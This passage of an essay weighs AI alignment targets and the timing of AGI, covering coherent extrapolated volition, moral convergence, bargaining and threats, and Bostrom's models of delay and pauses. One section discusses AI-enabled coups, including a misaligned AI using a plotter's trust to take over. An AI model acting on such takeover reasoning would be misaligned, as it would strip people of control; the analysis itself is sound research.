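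### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known attempt to define the more ambitious target is Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). In its example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his instruction without helping him, because he would have asked for box B if he had known where the diamond was. Yudkowsky calls what Fred wants in this sense his "volition", and "extrapolating" it means working out what he would choose under better conditions.

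An AI would work out what people would want if they not only knew more but also thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. For example, Fred might want to kill Steve out of hatred while sincerely believing that hatred never justifies killing. If the wish would horrify him once his hatred faded, it isn't part of his volition. The AI would also consider how people would influence one another as they grew wiser, instead of imagining each of them thinking alone.

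"Coherent" means that the AI acts only where many people's extrapolated wishes agree. The strength and clarity of those wishes count as well as the number of people who hold them, so a strong and clear preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60%. The AI needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks the AI should then stop people from destroying all the cheesecakes, but shouldn't fill everyone's life with them. If people's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should call a programmer or shut itself down.

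Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account, explains why people who disagree about morality might accept this plan. Two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron can still agree to settle it by experiment. Similarly, people can agree to act on what everyone would want after reflection, even though nobody yet knows what that is. The plan also avoids fixing one generation's values for ever. If the ancient Greeks had had a superintelligence, they might have told it to maximise glorious deaths in battle, and later generations would have been bound by that goal.

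The plan may prevent disasters without ensuring a very good future. After reflection, people might agree that nobody should turn them into paperclips but still disagree about most other things. Arbital's example is pizza toppings, which the AI should leave to the people eating the pizza. If people also disagreed about population size or the use of other galaxies, the AI would have to leave those choices to them too. Whether the future was very good would then depend on what people did with their freedom. Animals and digital minds would count only to the extent that people cared about them after reflection.

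Arbital also says that extrapolated volition is much too hard a target for the first AGI, which should carry out limited tasks instead. So the nearly trivial version of Sufficiency concerns a system that its inventor doesn't expect anyone to build first.

### A loyal AGI in a few hands

Today, even dictators need soldiers to use force and civil servants to run the government, and these people can refuse. *AI-enabled coups*, a report on how a small group could use AI to seize power, considers systems that surpass the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. It names heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects as the people most likely to attempt a coup, and warns that one could succeed even in an established democracy.

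Alignment makes a coup easier if it means obedience to the operator. A plotter who suspects that an AI has goals of its own takes a large risk by giving it command of an army. A reliably loyal AI removes that risk, as well as the need for willing soldiers. As one reader commented on *AI-enabled coups*, if AIs seized a country and handed it to the person who had asked for it, alignment would seem to be working. The same reader thinks that an attempted coup would also make it much easier for a misaligned AI to take over, because the plotter would have to trust the AI to seize power and would have few people to help control it. Developers could train an AI to refuse to help with coups, but it would then not be fully aligned with its operator.

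Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a companion essay to *No Easy Eutopia*, reports that a surprising number of people who read early drafts thought a dictator with good advice would discover what makes a future valuable and then pursue it. Whether a dictator would do so depends on how many people would respond to reflection in that way. If only one person in 1,000 would, a randomly chosen dictator has a 0.1% chance of being one of them, and a ruling group of ten has about a 1% chance of including one. If 10,000 people shared power, the group would almost certainly include at least one, but that person would have to persuade the others or bargain with them. People who seize power are also unlikely to be a random sample of the population.

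Hutchinson says longtermists have recently come to worry more about concentrated human power, as well as misaligned AI. One reason is that alignment looks more promising than it did ten years ago, because AI systems now understand what people mean. Another is that progress may be slow enough for a few people to plan how to exploit superintelligent AI, but too fast for institutions to keep up. If AI became superintelligent within days, nobody would have time to make such plans, and if it took many decades, governments could adapt. Hutchinson also mentions the state of American government. But she suspects that some of the shift has social causes, such as a wish to work with allies who find tyranny more believable than extinction.

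In the comments on her post, MacAskill reported a survey from the Existential Security Summit in February 2026. Respondents ranked nine areas by how strongly they would prioritize sending a highly capable person who could work on anything to each. AI-enabled concentration of human power came first and misaligned power-seeking AI second. AI's effect on how people reason and make decisions tied for third with governance after AGI, followed by biological risks, the character of AI systems, and AI wellbeing and rights. Only 16 people answered, and MacAskill warned that they were probably not typical even of people at the summit.

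The ranking also doesn't show that these 16 people think a human dictator is more dangerous than a misaligned AI, because one more person can achieve more on a neglected problem than on a larger one that many people already work on. MacAskill estimates that the effective altruism and AI safety communities still put 10 to 100 times as much money and labour into AI safety as into preventing extreme concentration of power.

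### What a company says it wants

Companies will probably have more say than philosophers over what the first AGI systems aim at. In his November 2025 essay *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, set out the division's goals. He calls it "basics but not enough" for an AI to be contained, "value aligned" and safe. He also wants to limit what AI systems may do by themselves, favor systems built for particular fields, and have companies, governments and the public cooperate. He thinks people would have to keep aligning a self-improving AI for as long as it existed.

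Suleyman therefore rejects Sufficiency if "aligned" means only that an AI has the right values and behaves safely. The future he describes has excellent medical care, cheap clean energy and a helpful AI companion for everyone who wants one, with humanity still in charge. Most people would be delighted with it. Nearly all of it concerns what people want now. Suleyman also asks "who gets to judge" whether developers are serving humanity, but doesn't answer.

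Older statements from other companies are broader but no more specific. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2024) quote OpenAI's aim to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity and Anthropic's aim to ensure that AI helps people and society flourish. A future could meet both aims and still fall far short of the best possible future.

### Futures that everyone likes

Forethought argued in *No Easy Eutopia* that a future could lose most of its possible value even if everybody in it was content. History gives some reason to take this seriously, because people, sometimes even the victims, have often accepted serious wrongs as normal. In a future with advanced AI, the losses might be even harder to notice.

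Society might, for example, treat digital minds like software, as property that owners can use however they like. Even if they didn't suffer, this could be a great loss, because trillions of them might live much worse lives than they could have had. If switching off a digital mind is a kind of death, people might cause death on an enormous scale. Owning a mind might also be wrong even if it enjoys its work. But giving digital minds full political rights could also go badly on some views. If a million of them could vote and their number doubled every year, they would outnumber ten billion humans within 14 years. Someone who thinks human values are especially important might regard that as a disaster.

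Bradley and Saad add that alignment itself might cause some of the harm. They imagine a company that creates Emma, a working computer copy of a human brain, and has to make sure she is safe. The company tricks her into thinking she has escaped, watches what she does, and then erases her memory and adjusts her mind whenever she makes a choice it dislikes. If Emma has interests, much of this looks deeply wrong. They argue that aligning the successors of today's language models could involve similar wrongs, if those systems also merit moral consideration. Bradley and Saad think developers should delay creating such systems until they know how to avoid mistreating them, but don't claim that ethical alignment is impossible.

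Population size is another example. Forethought points out that if American women had kept having at least four children each on average, the United States would now have over a billion people. A total utilitarian might count the missing lives as an enormous loss, but hardly anyone feels it, because people who were never born can't complain. A small and very happy civilisation among the stars might be missing far more people without noticing. But on a critical-level view, the mistake might be creating too many lives that are only mildly happy.

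Any way of allocating space could go wrong. First-come, first-served claims and auctions would favour the powerful and the rich, but if everyone alive gets an equal share and can't easily trade it, many galaxies will go to people who have no use for them or who use them badly. Some environmentalists would want to leave most of the cosmos untouched, and anyone who thinks a planet full of happy people is better than a lifeless one would consider nearly all of it wasted.

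Someone with an easygoing view of value could reply that a future which satisfies everyone in it is good enough. Forethought's examples show that such a future would be seriously flawed according to many other moral views, and that some questions, such as whether to settle the galaxies, have no answer that is acceptable on all of them. The examples don't refute the easygoing view itself.

### Multiplying five factors

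Forethought uses a toy model to show how a few mistakes could ruin a future that otherwise went well. In the model, the future's value depends on five factors, such as how well society treats digital minds, how it handles population size and how much variety there is. Each factor gets a score between 0 and 1, and the value is the product of the five scores, so one very low score makes the value very low. Even a score of 0.8 on every factor gives a value of only about 0.33.

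If the scores are independent and each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average value of a future is 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. The 75th percentile is only about 0.034, while the 99.9th is about 0.48. Forethought treats the 99.9th percentile as the best feasible future in this model, although elsewhere the essay uses the 99.99th, which would be about 0.64. Depending on the definition, the average future is therefore worth between 5% and 7% of a best feasible one, and fewer than 2% of futures are mostly great.

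These results depend heavily on the assumptions. With two factors instead of five, the average value would be 0.25, and with ten it would be about 0.001. The assumption that the scores are independent also matters, because a wise and careful society would probably do well on many questions at once. If the five scores always rose and fell together, the average value would be about 0.17, and roughly 13% of futures would be mostly great. If aligned AGI kept every score at 0.5 or above, but the scores were otherwise random and independent, the average would be about 0.24. The model illustrates well how a single failure could do great damage, but we can't use it to estimate how likely such a failure is.

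A more basic objection is that the model cannot represent futures worse than extinction, because the product of positive numbers is always positive. Suppose society fills the galaxies with digital minds and most of them suffer. The treatment of digital minds would then need a negative score, and success on other factors, such as the number of galaxies settled, would make the future worse. If one factor ranged from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1, the average value would be zero and half of all futures would be worse than extinction.

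If two factors were negative, their product would be positive, so two terrible failures would count as a success. It would be better to count the bad things separately and subtract them. A future with goods worth 0.3 and suffering worth 0.5 would then have a value of −0.2. This change gives a reason to prevent suffering before expanding, which the original model leaves out.

### Would people come to agree?

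Even if very few possible futures are close to the best, people might reach one by aiming for it, just as engineers build aeroplanes even though most ways of arranging metal don't produce one. *Convergence and Compromise* considers two main ways this could happen. Most people with power might come to hold accurate moral views and act on them, or a smaller number might do so and get most of what they want by trading with everyone else.

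AI gives some reason to hope that people will come to agree on moral questions. Many moral disputes rest on factual mistakes or bad reasoning, which superintelligent advisers could help correct. With their help, each person could run billions of simulations of how their views would develop over millions of years of thought. Nick Bostrom has compared the greatest human philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, because they are only just able to do philosophy at all, so better minds might make progress where people have failed.

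But advice can't remove every disagreement. Hassan, in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, calls a moral disagreement fundamental if it would persist among rational people who knew all the relevant non-moral facts and were willing to change their minds. Forethought expects many such disagreements, because moral views that agree about ordinary choices can split over extreme ones, like the train lines in Alexander's comparison, which share a track before they diverge. With advanced technology, someone who cares only about pleasure might want beings in constant bliss with hardly any desires, while someone who cares about satisfying desires would see little value in such beings.

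Past moral progress is only limited evidence that people would overcome these differences. Much of it happened because people who suffered injustice protested and organised. Chickens can't do that, and humans kill about 200 million of them a day. Digital minds might not either, if their designers made them unable to complain.

Forethought's main argument is a dilemma about moral realism, the view that there are objective moral facts. If moral realism is true, the facts may be so strange that people who learned them wouldn't want to act on them. If it is false, there is little reason to expect people with different starting points to end up with the same values, since even two people who want only to maximise pleasure may define it differently.

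The dilemma is a good reason to doubt that nearly everyone would agree on every detail. It is a weaker reason to think people wouldn't act on strange moral truths, because many have given up a great deal for religious or political ideas that their grandparents would have found bizarre. But people may decide not to listen to AI advisers. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook, and owners of AI advisers might do the same. Forethought gives the example of buying your partner a birthday present even though you suspect that, after endless reflection, you would see no reason to put your partner ahead of a stranger.

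Abundance is another source of hope, because a person can use only so many houses, and someone a billion times richer than today's rich might spend nearly everything on other people. Forethought thinks abundance will probably increase the share of resources that goes to altruism, but doubts that altruism will get most of them. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return, though the comparison is slightly unfair because they may give away more later. Some selfish desires may also have no limit, such as wanting more copies of oneself or a bigger collection of galaxies than a rival has.

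Forethought rejects the idea that, if people won't agree, the best way to get a good future is to seize power for oneself. Someone with a billionth of the world's power who multiplied it by 100 would still have only a ten-millionth. If many people would come to agree after reflection, the future is worth much more to begin with, so a small improvement in everyone's prospects achieves more than a large increase in one person's power.

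### Trade between people who disagree

People don't have to agree if they can strike a good enough bargain. Tomasik (2013) argued in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* that groups with different values may all do better by compromising than by fighting over who takes everything. Suppose most people would be satisfied with a happy civilisation in the Milky Way, while a small minority wants to create as much happiness as possible. The majority could keep the Milky Way and let the minority have the other 20 billion or so galaxies within reach. Both groups would then get almost everything they wanted.

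This makes easily satisfied views a source of optimism, because even a group with very little power might get a future that was nearly ideal by its own standards. Similarly, if most people were indifferent to digital minds, a minority that cared about them could pay for their better treatment. Superintelligent AI could also find deals that nobody would notice today and enforce them.

Trade works much less well when every group wants as many resources as possible for a different purpose. Suppose two groups each hold half of the galaxies, and one wants bliss while the other wants wisdom. If value is proportional to resources, each group gets 50% of what it could have had with all the galaxies. If they can create beings who are 90% as blissful as possible and also 90% as wise, both groups can rise from 50% to 90%. If the best compromise achieves only 50% of each, neither gains. Similar values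 can make agreement harder. Two groups that each want to fill the universe with worship of their own god may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

Trade also won't produce a future that is good by the right standard unless somebody with resources holds that standard, which is another reason to worry about concentrated power. And the rules have to permit the trade. A majority might ban something it considers unnatural, even if a minority considers it the most valuable thing in the universe and would do no harm by creating it.

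### How threats could spoil a bargain

A willingness to bargain can also make people vulnerable to threats. Suppose Bob cares deeply about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless Bob hands over his resources. If he gives in, he has fewer resources for what he values, and if he refuses, she may carry out the threat. Either way, Bob may wish Alice had never existed, whereas ordinary trade would have left them both better off.

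Carrying out even a few threats could cancel most of the good in the future. Suppose people use 99% of all resources well and 1% to carry out threats, and a galaxy used to cause misery does 100 times as much harm as a galaxy used well does good. The total value is 0.99 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01, which is worse than extinction.

Coherent extrapolated volition might face a similar problem, depending on how the AI combines people's wishes. One proposal is to have people negotiate. If they fail to agree, a randomly chosen person becomes dictator. In a note added to Arbital's page in 2023, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with finding a flaw in this. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as the best future is good. If the best future is worth 1, failing to agree would be worth −0.01 on average to the other 99%, so they would do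 better to give the 1% everything in return for a promise not to create the hell. Yudkowsky accepts that this is reason enough not to use a random dictator as the fallback in negotiations.

If threats use up a small but significant share of resources, Forethought expects a mostly-great future only on a narrow range of views. These views are bounded, meaning they put a ceiling on value, and they subtract bads directly from goods without giving the bads much extra weight. If people can prevent threats, trade should lead to a mostly-great future on bounded views, and only linear views remain a serious problem. Forethought says it hasn't studied threats in depth and isn't sure that a legal system able to prevent them would be stable. There is little public research on the subject, partly because writing about threats might make them more likely.

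### Paying for what everyone values a little

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) describes a form of trade that could work even when everyone wants unlimited resources. A moral public good is something that many people want for moral reasons, such as an end to extreme poverty, but that each has too little reason to pay for alone. Suppose a million people each own a galaxy, which they could fill with copies of themselves or with a flourishing civilisation that everyone values. Each person cares 1,000 times as much about their own copies as about such a civilisation, and not at all about anyone else's copies.

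Suppose a million people each control one galaxy, and each values a galaxy of flourishing civilisations one-thousandth as much as a galaxy of copies of themselves. Acting separately, they all make copies of themselves. If they all agree to create flourishing civilisations instead, each person gives up one galaxy of copies and gets a million galaxies of flourishing civilisations. By each person's own standards, this is 1,000 times better, even though nobody has become less selfish.

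A second example includes basic needs. Ten billion people share $100 trillion, or $10,000 each. Spending on basic needs becomes less valuable the more a person has already spent on them. A dollar spent on copies of oneself is always worth 0.025 units, while a dollar that anyone spends on the shared good is worth only 0.000000000005 units to each person, so a person acting alone would never buy the shared good. But if everyone agrees to contribute a dollar, the resulting $10 billion of the shared good is worth 0.05 units to each person, twice as much as a dollar spent on copies.

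| Who controls the money | Basic needs | Copies of themselves | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | $400 | Almost $100 trillion | $0 |
| Ten billion people acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| Ten billion people acting together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

Spreading power widely is therefore not enough in this example, because people also have to act together. Each person would prefer to let everyone else contribute to the shared good, and a voluntary agreement may not solve this. An agreement that takes effect only if everybody signs will fail if one person refuses. If it needs only 90% of people, each person can hope that enough others will sign without them. People might even alter their own minds to stop caring about the shared good, since nobody would then ask them to contribute.

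For this reason, Forethought tentatively favours widely shared power under a government that can tax people to fund the goods they vote for. But a small group could seize such a government and use its power, so its design would have to guard against coups as well as free-riders.

Cooperation might not help if people's preferences differ from those in the examples. Someone who always gives 5% of their income to good causes, however much good it does, won't give more because others have agreed to contribute. A dictator might fund more of the shared good than a large population would. Suppose everyone insists on spending $5,000 on comforts before paying for anything else. Ten billion people would spend $50 trillion on comforts, leaving half the money for the shared good, while a dictator would spend $5,000 and have almost all of the money left.

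People might also agree to fund the wrong things. A nationalist who values national glory 100 times as much as the flourishing of all humanity would rather work with a billion fellow citizens on the first than with ten billion people on the second. Other groups might fund cruel punishments, or efforts to leave most of space empty. Forethought doesn't expect such cases to outweigh the benefits of cooperation, because most people's values aren't directly opposed. Large groups that care about the same thing would also be easier to threaten, and people who give great weight to suffering might lose more from those threats than they gained from cooperation.

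## Does a great future need AGI, and what does waiting cost?

Necessity is the premise that people must build AGI to reach a future as good as the one aligned AGI would bring. If it is true, never building AGI would be a great loss. It doesn't follow that people should hurry, because building AGI in 500 years would still meet this requirement. Arguments for speed often treat the loss from never building AGI as if it were the loss from building it later.

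### Soares on humanity without superintelligence

In a 2022 essay, Soares argued that superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future but far from sufficient. He imagines that something stops humans from ever developing advanced AI or greatly increasing their own intelligence. He estimates an 80% chance that others would eventually overpower them (50% for an alien species and 30% for a misaligned AI built by aliens).

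He expects aliens to exist because humans seem to have appeared early, perhaps within a billion years or so of when life first became possible. If intelligent life is common, the first species to arise will spread and claim everything, so new ones can appear only near the beginning of the universe's history, whereas if it is very rare, a species could arise at almost any point. Our early appearance is therefore some evidence that intelligent life is common. The nearest aliens are probably more than 100 million light years away, since closer ones could have reached Earth already.

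Soares also thinks human minds are too limited to find the best uses of a universe. People can hold fewer than ten things in working memory, while a superintelligence might attend to millions of complex thoughts at once. His default guess is that giving up superintelligence altogether would make the future orders of magnitude worse.

His estimates are much more favourable if nobody disturbs the unaided humans. He then gives them about a 14% chance of achieving at least 95% of the future's potential value, and a 68% chance of a "weak utopia", which falls short of that but is at least as good as filling the reachable universe with glorious, merely human civilisations. He puts the chance of a future worse than an empty universe at about 1%. These odds assume that dissatisfied groups can always leave and try another way of living. Without that freedom, he sees a big chance that humanity gets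 stuck in a bad state.

How much of his case rests on aliens depends on the value of a weak utopia, which his definition leaves open. If it is worth half of the potential, undisturbed humans achieve about 47% on average, and an 80% chance of losing everything to aliens cuts this to about 9%. The aliens then do more damage than the limits of human minds. If a weak utopia is worth only 1%, undisturbed humans average about 14%, and most of the loss comes from those limits. (Soares doesn't think aliens would waste everything. He expects a future under them to be much better than an empty universe, but far worse than one under unaided humans.)

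The guesses about aliens are weak support for a premise this important. They rely on the timing of a single species, and Soares calls his numbers off-the-cuff. His thought experiment also rules out human enhancement as well as AI, so at most it shows that a great future needs minds better than ours, which might be enhanced humans.

### Is stagnation as bad as extinction?

One can also defend Necessity by arguing that a world without AGI would stagnate, and that permanent stagnation is itself an existential catastrophe. Suppose extinction realises 0% of humanity's potential, stagnation 0.0000001% and a flourishing future 50%. Stagnation then loses about as much of that potential as extinction does.

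The arithmetic is right on a linear view. On a bounded view that scores a happy civilisation in one solar system at 0.8 out of 1, permanent stagnation at that level loses only a fifth of the possible value. The argument also assumes that technology would stagnate without AGI. Defenders of this assumption cite the difficulty of settling other stars, governing societies light years apart and protecting Earth from disasters. Most of these examples suggest that AI would make progress much faster, but they don't show that people couldn't solve these problems slowly, or with specialised AI that falls short of AGI.

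Suppose unaided people need 100,000 years to do what AGI could do in a century. The lost time is only about 0.01% of a billion-year future. The greater problem is surviving the wait. If people face only natural risks, which Ord estimates at about one in ten thousand per century, they have a 90% chance of lasting 1,000 centuries. If new weapons and other technologies raise the risk to 1% per century, the chance falls to about one in 23,000. A slow route to a great future is therefore plausible only if people can make the world very safe without AGI.

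Soares doesn't expect humanity to give up superintelligence permanently, and he wants to delay it until people have solved alignment. He and Yudkowsky have since called for a worldwide ban with no time limit, but according to Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), they still seem to favour building superintelligence after a very long delay. Their position is consistent with Necessity, provided the ban can end.

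### What a delay costs if every future life counts

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, calculated the cost of settling space later than we might. He considers only the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, and assumes it has 10¹³ stars. A computer built around a star might perform 10⁴² operations per second, and simulating a human mind takes about 10¹⁷. The supercluster could therefore support

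10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸

human lives at a time. If each lasts a century, every century of delay loses 10³⁸ lives. That is about 3 × 10²⁸ lives per second, which Bostrom rounds up to 10²⁹. For readers who doubt that computers could support people, he also gives a figure for biological humans. With ten billion around each star, the supercluster would hold 10²³ of them, and a second's delay would still lose more than ten trillion lives.

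Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk matters more than speed, because the resources will last for billions of years and nobody can realistically change the date of settlement by more than years or decades. He says that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. The table reconstructs the comparison for a future that lasts a billion years.

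| | Digital people | Biological people |
|---|---|---|
| Lives lost per year of delay | 10³⁶ | 10²¹ |
| Lives in a billion years | 10⁴⁵ | 10³⁰ |
| Expected lives gained by cutting the risk by one percentage point | 10⁴³ | 10²⁸ |
| Delay that would cancel the gain | 10 million years | 10 million years |

The number of people each star can support does not affect the bottom row, because it multiplies the loss from delay and the gain from safety equally. A decade's delay loses one part in 100 million of the future, so it is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by more than a millionth of a percentage point. The acceptable delay is longer if success is uncertain, because a delay loses nothing in worlds where humanity would have failed anyway. If a delay raises the chance of success from 50% to 51%, it could last almost 20 million years and still increase the expected value of the future.

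According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Astronomical waste*, writers often use Bostrom's phrase "astronomical waste" for the loss from never expanding into space, although he used it in his paper for the loss from expanding late.

Bostrom's comparison assumes that later lives count as much, or nearly as much, as earlier ones, and that at least a significant part of value keeps growing with the population. It also leaves open how much a delay would improve safety. Waiting helps only if people use the time to make AI safer and nothing else destroys them first.

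Binder (2021) weighs these two dangers against each other in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the chance that AGI goes well grows by a larger percentage each year than the chance of surviving other dangers falls. Suppose AGI would now have a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe, safety work cuts that risk by a tenth each year, and other dangers carry a 0.1% risk of existential catastrophe per year. The best plan is to wait about 29 years, until the risk from AGI is about 0.9%, which raises the overall chance of success from 80% to 96%. If the other dangers are ten times as great, the best wait is about 8 years, and the chance of success rises only to 84%.

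Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. This is compatible with Bostrom's figure of 10 million years because, on this view, a year's delay loses almost no value in itself, but the expected loss is large if the world might end during that year.

### If only people now alive count

Bostrom pointed out in 2003 that the answer changes a great deal for anyone who counts only the interests of existing people. If nobody now alive will live to see the stars settled, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each person, which is terrible but comparable to other great tragedies. If some people alive today might live to benefit, speed matters as well as safety, because they could die of old age while they wait.

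The 2026 paper works this out in detail. Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and medicine developed by superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average. After a successful launch, their risk of death would fall to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, with a probability x that everyone dies, launching gives people longer lives on average if

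(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40.

This holds for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives, the risk would have to be below 33%, or below 67% if life would also be twice as good.

People can also wait for AI to become safer. In Bostrom's basic timing model, 2.5% of people die each year before the launch, and the risk from AI falls at a steady rate. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ the rate afterwards (1/1,400) and r the rate at which the risk falls. People should launch once the risk is down to

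(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r).

If safety work cuts the risk by a tenth each year, r is about 0.105 and the formula gives 18.6%, so someone who starts with a 20% risk should wait only 8 months. The earlier example, with the same starting risk and rate of progress, recommended waiting 29 years and accepting a final risk of 0.9%, almost entirely because the two calculations differ in whose lives they count.

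The table gives some of the waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Yearly cut in the risk from AI | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
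| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

A long wait makes sense only if the risk starts high and falls at a moderate pace. If the risk falls very fast, a short wait is enough, and if it hardly falls at all, waiting does little to reduce it.

In Bostrom's model, if the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, discounting future years of life by 3% a year lengthens the best wait from 8 months to 2.6 years. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, people should launch at once. If they are moderately averse to gambling with their lives as well, they should wait about a year.

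Safety work may also speed up once researchers have the actual system to study. In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after AGI becomes possible, then 25% a year for a year, and 5% a year after that, so it roughly halves in the first 1.3 years. Someone who faces a 20% or 50% risk at the start does best to pause for those 1.3 years and then launch. Bostrom's motto for such cases is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach AGI quickly and pause briefly before they deploy it. The rates are assumptions, so the scenario doesn't show whether a real pause would reduce the risk this much.

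Bostrom's limits are far higher than Growiec and Prettner's 0.28%, mainly because the people in his model gain centuries of life as well as higher consumption. Like theirs, his limits apply to the probability that everyone dies. A misaligned AI might let people live, so he says the tolerable probability of misalignment could be as high as 100% on his assumptions. The calculation leaves out the loss of the long-run future, which is the subject of the argument about AGI.

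### Is the starting point too narrow?

Critics have mostly attacked the moral assumptions. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one commenter objected that existing people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. They also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. The surgery comparison leaves these wishes out. Another commenter pointed out that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled the whole future on a slim chance of immortality.

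Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse this moral view as the whole truth. He thinks it might be one part of a more plausible view, and that it is useful to work out what each part implies. He added that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally. That may be true, but most voters would probably still be horrified by the end of humanity, even if everyone now alive lived well until then.

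In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström doubts that many people would accept even a 1% risk of annihilation by AI in return for living to 1,000. He also criticises the paper for ignoring consent. He concedes that requiring everybody's consent would amount to a ban, but thinks the support of a solid majority of the world's population is a reasonable condition. The consent objection remains even if Bostrom's numbers are right, just as a surgeon who knows that an operation is worth the risk still needs the patient's permission.

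The model also leaves out fates worse than death, such as permanent servitude under whoever controls the AI. Even a small chance of these could matter a great deal, because the technology that extends life would extend misery too. If a launch had a 10% chance of giving everyone 1,400 years of life, each five times as bad as an ordinary year is good, the tolerable risk of extinction would fall from 97% to 37%.

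Another commenter thought that the paper gives too little attention to longevity research that doesn't need AGI. Bostrom agrees that such research would make waiting more attractive. In the scenario with the 1.3-year pause, the best pause is about 15 years if the starting risk is 50%, medicine has already cut the death rate to that of healthy 20-year-olds, and people discount the future by only 1.5% a year. Longevity research could therefore ease the conflict between wanting long lives and wanting a safe transition.

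### What can go wrong during a pause

Even on the view that lost time matters very little, a pause can do harm. Bostrom lists many ways this could happen. Work might continue in secret or move to less scrupulous developers. An exemption for national security could shift it to the military, with less oversight and a greater danger of a coup. Computing hardware might keep improving, so that AI advanced extremely fast once the pause ended. Meanwhile, the world would still face engineered diseases and other dangers that aligned AI might have reduced.

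Binder adds that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept larger gambles than humanity as a whole should. Spreading safety techniques may therefore not always reduce existential risk, because making a system safer might lead such an actor to launch it.

A temporary pause could also become permanent. Decision-makers might find a reason to extend it each time it was due to end, and those in charge might always be fairly young and healthy people who could wait decades themselves. If Necessity is true and value is linear, a one percentage point chance of a permanent ban reduces expected value by about as much as 10 million years of delay.

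Suppose a careful developer could launch now with a 20% risk of catastrophe, or pause for ten years and halve the risk. The pause has a 3% chance of turning into a permanent ban, which is worth nothing in this example. There is also a 10% chance that a careless rival launches first, with a 40% risk. Other dangers add a 1% risk over the decade. The chance of success with the pause is

0.99 × (0.87 × 0.9 + 0.10 × 0.6) = 0.83,

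compared with 0.80 for launching now. The pause is still worthwhile, but it gains only about 3 percentage points instead of 10. If the chance of the rival launching first were above about 22%, the pause would do more harm than good. The ten lost years hardly affect the answer.

The kind of pause therefore matters more than its length. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to use up its lead on extra precautions, because this needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. But leads may last only a few months. A government moratorium can last longer, but it carries more risk of militarisation or of staying in place too long. An international ban with good verification would do the most to stop rivals, but it is the most likely to become permanent, and enforcing it might require a dangerous amount of surveillance and control.

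### The value of keeping options open

People who delay AGI can still build it later, but they may not be able to recover from launching a misaligned one. Waiting therefore has extra value if they expect to learn something that would change their decision. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is equally likely to be 5% or 60%, and nobody can yet tell which. Launching now has a 67.5% chance of success. If a few years of testing would reveal the true risk, people could launch if it was 5% and, if it was 60%, keep working until it fell to 20%. Their chance of success would then be 87.5%, minus any chance lost by waiting.

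Learning the true risk has no value if people would launch anyway. Suppose safety work couldn't reduce the 60% risk. Someone who thinks a future without AGI would achieve 14% of what is possible should still accept a 40% chance of success, so the test wouldn't change their decision. Someone who thinks that future would achieve 50% should refuse to launch in the dangerous case, and the option to wait raises their expected value from 0.675 to 0.725. People who are less confident in Necessity therefore have more reason to keep open the option of never building AGI.

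*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes a model of such testing. Developers don't know the starting risk, which could be from 1% to 99%, and run a new test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth. More dangerous systems are more likely to fail a test. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.5 to 3 years and cuts the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, developers can launch sooner if systems keep passing, which shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years but slightly raises the risk. Testing improves the expected outcome in both cases, though by less than 4%, partly because Bostrom assumes that the tests are infrequent and not very sensitive.

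A pause keeps options open only if people can end it when the evidence is good and extend it when the evidence is bad. Neither a pause with a fixed end date nor a ban that nobody can lift meets this condition. Bostrom adds that tests are valuable only if the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results. A developer gains nothing from a test if it would launch after a failure anyway for fear of a rival.

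## Combining the premises into an expected value

To compare the two futures in the argument, let p be the probability that AGI is aligned, A the expected value of the future if it is, and M the expected value if it is misaligned. Extinction without valuable successors is worth 0 and a best feasible future is worth 1, as before. The expected value of the future is then

pA + (1 − p)M.

If somebody moves a probability d from the misaligned future to the aligned one, the expected value rises by

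d × (A − M).

The table shows the gain from work that makes alignment one percentage point more likely, so that d is 0.01.

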